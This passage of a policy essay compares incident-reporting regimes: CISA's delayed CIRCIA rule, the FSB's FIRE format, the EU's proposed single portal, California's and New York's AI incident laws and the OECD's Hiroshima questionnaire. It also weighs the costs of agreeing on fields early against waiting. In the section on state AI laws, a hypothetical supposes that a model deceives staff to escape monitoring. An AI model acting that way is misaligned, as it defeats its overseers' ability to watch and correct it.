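The rule is not yet in force. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and later targets of May and September 2026. It sent the final text to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was continuing in November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the likely effective date. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule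 to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The final text may therefore recognise more reports than the proposal did.

CISA's cost estimates suggest that a common form would save less than common definitions. It expected the rule to cover 316,244 organisations, which would send 210,525 reports between 2023 and 2033, or about two reports for every three organisations. The largest part of the estimated $1.4 billion cost to industry was reading and understanding the rule, followed by preserving records and then reporting. Every organisation has to work out whether an incident would count, but many will never file a report. A common form would save relatively more for chip inventories, because every firm covered would file on a schedule.

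### A financial format that authorities can take in parts

Financial supervisors tried a shared core for incident reports. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities worldwide, finished its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) in April 2025. The FSB says it developed FIRE with private-sector experts and designed it to work alongside existing systems (FSB, 2025).

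FIRE has 87 items, 39 of them optional, according to a summary by the Bank for International Settlements, *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026). The items cover who is reporting, what happened, how bad it was, and what caused it. The format gives each incident an identifier, uses standard categories and scales of impact, and separates a firm's initial, intermediate and final reports. It also comes with a data model that software can read.

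The authorities agreed on the content of a report, but FIRE leaves each of them to decide which incidents firms must report and how soon. Authorities may also adopt only part of the format, rename its fields and choose which items are essential. They may ignore it altogether, as A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes finalised format for FIRE framework* (2025) explains. The FSB had little choice but to allow this, since it cannot make national law and many of its members already had reporting systems.

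This freedom can greatly shrink the shared core. If two authorities each choose 60 of the 87 items independently, they may have as few as 33 in common (60 + 60 − 87). If both commit to the 48 items that aren't optional and each adds 12 others, they will share at least 48. Both firms and officials would benefit from that commitment, and each authority would give up only the right to leave out items that the FSB already considers basic.

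Before FIRE was finished, GFMA (2024), a trade association for large financial firms, warned that if only some countries adopted it, firms would have to keep their old processes for the others and build new ones for the adopters. A bank in ten countries, three of which adopt FIRE, might for a while have one more system than before. The bank would benefit only once enough authorities had switched for it to retire some of its old systems.

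### A European portal becomes 27

The European Commission proposed a single reporting portal in November 2025. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run it, and firms would use it to report under five EU laws on data protection, network security, financial firms' resilience, electronic identification and critical infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*. A firm would report once, and the portal would pass the information to the right authorities.

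France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden objected to the portal. Agenda Digitale's *Cyber, Europa divisa* describes how they agreed that reporting should be simpler but gave three reasons against this approach. Each country already had a working system, so another layer could give firms more work. Most of the firms that have to report operate mainly in one country. A single store of information about weaknesses across the EU would also be an extremely attractive target for a hostile state.

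The third objection is the strongest, given what happened to the American chemical security tool. Companies raised a similar worry with CISA in June 2026 about pooling details of their systems and unfixed weaknesses. The first objection is weaker, because the extra layer would add complexity only if firms still had to use the national systems. The second is a good reason to let a local water company report locally, but it doesn't help a cloud provider with customers in 20 countries.

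On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on a compromise. Each country would have one national entry point for reports under the various EU laws, and there would be an EU-level information point, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) adds that the Council also wants more uniform notifications and clearer arrangements for cross-border incidents. The compromise is not yet law. Talks with the European Parliament will start once its members have agreed on a position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

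Reports filed through the same portal would still have different deadlines. The Council would give firms 96 hours to report a breach of personal data, up from 72 now, and require a report only if the breach was likely to create a high risk for the people affected. The EU's network security law, NIS2, requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. A cloud provider whose customer database leaks during an attack could therefore use one national portal but still have to check two deadlines and two thresholds.

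### Three state laws on AI incidents

American states are now creating similar differences in their AI laws. California's SB 53 gives the developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires annual outside audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster.

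A firm can always meet two reporting deadlines by sending both reports by the earlier one. Suppose a developer discovers on Monday 1 March 2027 that one of its models has been deceiving staff to escape monitoring. If both reporting periods start that day, New York's report is due on Thursday and California's on 16 March. The developer can send both on Thursday and correct California's later, since SB 53 allows amended reports.

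But the periods may not start at once. California counts from the discovery of the incident. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York act, her office said the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer that investigates for two weeks before confirming an incident might think that its New York report is due on 18 March, two days after its California report. A form with separate boxes for the dates of first evidence and confirmation would show officials in both states when the firm reached each stage, although only the law can settle which date starts the reporting period.

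Definitions are harder to reconcile than deadlines, because the same event may be a reportable incident in one state and not in another. A cautious developer could report every event that meets any state's definition, but each report is also an admission that something went wrong.

Neither California's law nor New York's includes a reporting form. California's SB 53 requires a report to include four items: the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The state's Office of Emergency Services decides how reports are filed. Because so few items are required, the two states could still agree on a common core set with little effort.

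Authorities should begin with a shared incident number. If a developer reports one incident to three states and somebody combines the files, it will look like three incidents unless the reports share a number. Derivatives regulators needed years to solve the same problem with trade codes. Only a few developers are in this position, and filling in three short forms is not a great burden for them. An accurate count matters more because serious incidents should be rare, and officials will be drawing conclusions from very few cases.

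Under SB 53's version of mutual recognition, California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal one is about as strict or stricter. Like CISA's exception, this is useful only once there are other reporting rules that qualify.

A federal law could supply a common standard. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Representative Lori Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act. The new version would expand safety incident reporting and displace only state AI laws that are less strict. Trahan's Republican co-author had not accepted the changes, so the text may well change again.

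A law of this kind would set a minimum and let states ask for more, but it could lead to disputes over which law is stricter. If Congress gave developers ten days to report but covered more kinds of incident than New York does, the federal law would have a wider scope and a more lenient deadline. Congress could avoid the problem by letting states add requirements but requiring them to accept the federal form for the fields it covers.

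### One questionnaire for AI developers

AI developers have one questionnaire that several governments support. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework for it. Organisations answer the same questions in seven areas, including how they identify risks, secure their systems and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers.

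The governments thus agreed on a single form, but it consists mostly of open questions answered in prose. *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?* (OECD, 2025) reviews replies from 20 organisations and describes what they did. It reports, for example, that techniques such as watermarking were still at an early stage outside some large technology firms. Comparing how well the organisations did these things is much harder. Two developers may both answer that they hire outsiders to attack their models before release, even though one paid for three days of testing and the other for three months.

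Governments could agree on this form fairly easily because it is voluntary and required no changes to laws, deadlines or penalties. They will find it harder to agree on a form where firms report how many days of testing they paid for, and harder still if the answer can lead to a fine. The framework is useful for finding out which questions developers can answer, and those that produce clear answers could become fields with units.

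### Agreeing now or waiting

An early agreement may lock in a bad definition. BIS's 2024 threshold for computing clusters left out the bit length of an operation, and if five governments had copied it, all five would have had to correct it. Waiting also gives people time to develop a better vocabulary, such as MITRE ATT&CK, a standard list of attackers' methods. In November 2026 CISA added terms from that list to its voluntary incident form so that analysts can spot links between reports more easily.

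The history of the American cyber rules shows how a late report can lose influence. The Homeland Security report reached Congress eight months late, less than two months after the SEC had adopted its own disclosure rule. Wiley noted that the report might have come too late to affect that rule. If it had been on time, it would have come out about six months before the SEC's decision. The SEC might still have written a different rule, since it wanted to inform investors, but it could have consulted the report's model first.

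The Bank of England was drafting a template for incident reports while the FSB was still working on FIRE, and it designed the template to be "as interoperable as possible" with FIRE and other future regimes, according to GFMA. This was better timing because a regulator can easily change a field before it publishes its form, whereas the same change requires a consultation and a year's notice once 300 firms have built software around the form.

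The choice doesn't have to be the same for every field. Suppose that correcting a field that several authorities share would cost each firm $20,000, because the authorities have to renegotiate it and everybody's software has to change. If the authorities wait, each will invent its own version of the field, and merging these later will cost each firm $10,000 (both figures are invented). If *q* is the chance that an early definition turns out to be wrong, then:

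expected cost of agreeing now = *q* × $20,000

cost of waiting = $10,000

Agreeing now is cheaper if *q* is below 50%. The chance is surely much lower for a company code, a serial number or the date of a count, whose meanings haven't changed in decades. It may well be higher for a chip's performance, because BIS has already had to change its criteria twice, or for the seriousness of an AI incident, because there are still few examples.

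For security controls, authorities may not need to agree at first. The banking industry drew up the Cyber Risk Institute Profile itself, and cloud companies could write a similar merged questionnaire for chip security while governments negotiate.

Malaysia hasn't settled the fields of its planned disclosure law, so it is in roughly the position the Bank of England was in. Its officials could copy the fields for product, quantity and ultimate parent company from BIS's monthly reports, add the site and serial numbers that BIS left out, and keep their own deadlines and penalties. Suppliers could then use much of the same data for both governments, and each government would keep control over its own rules.
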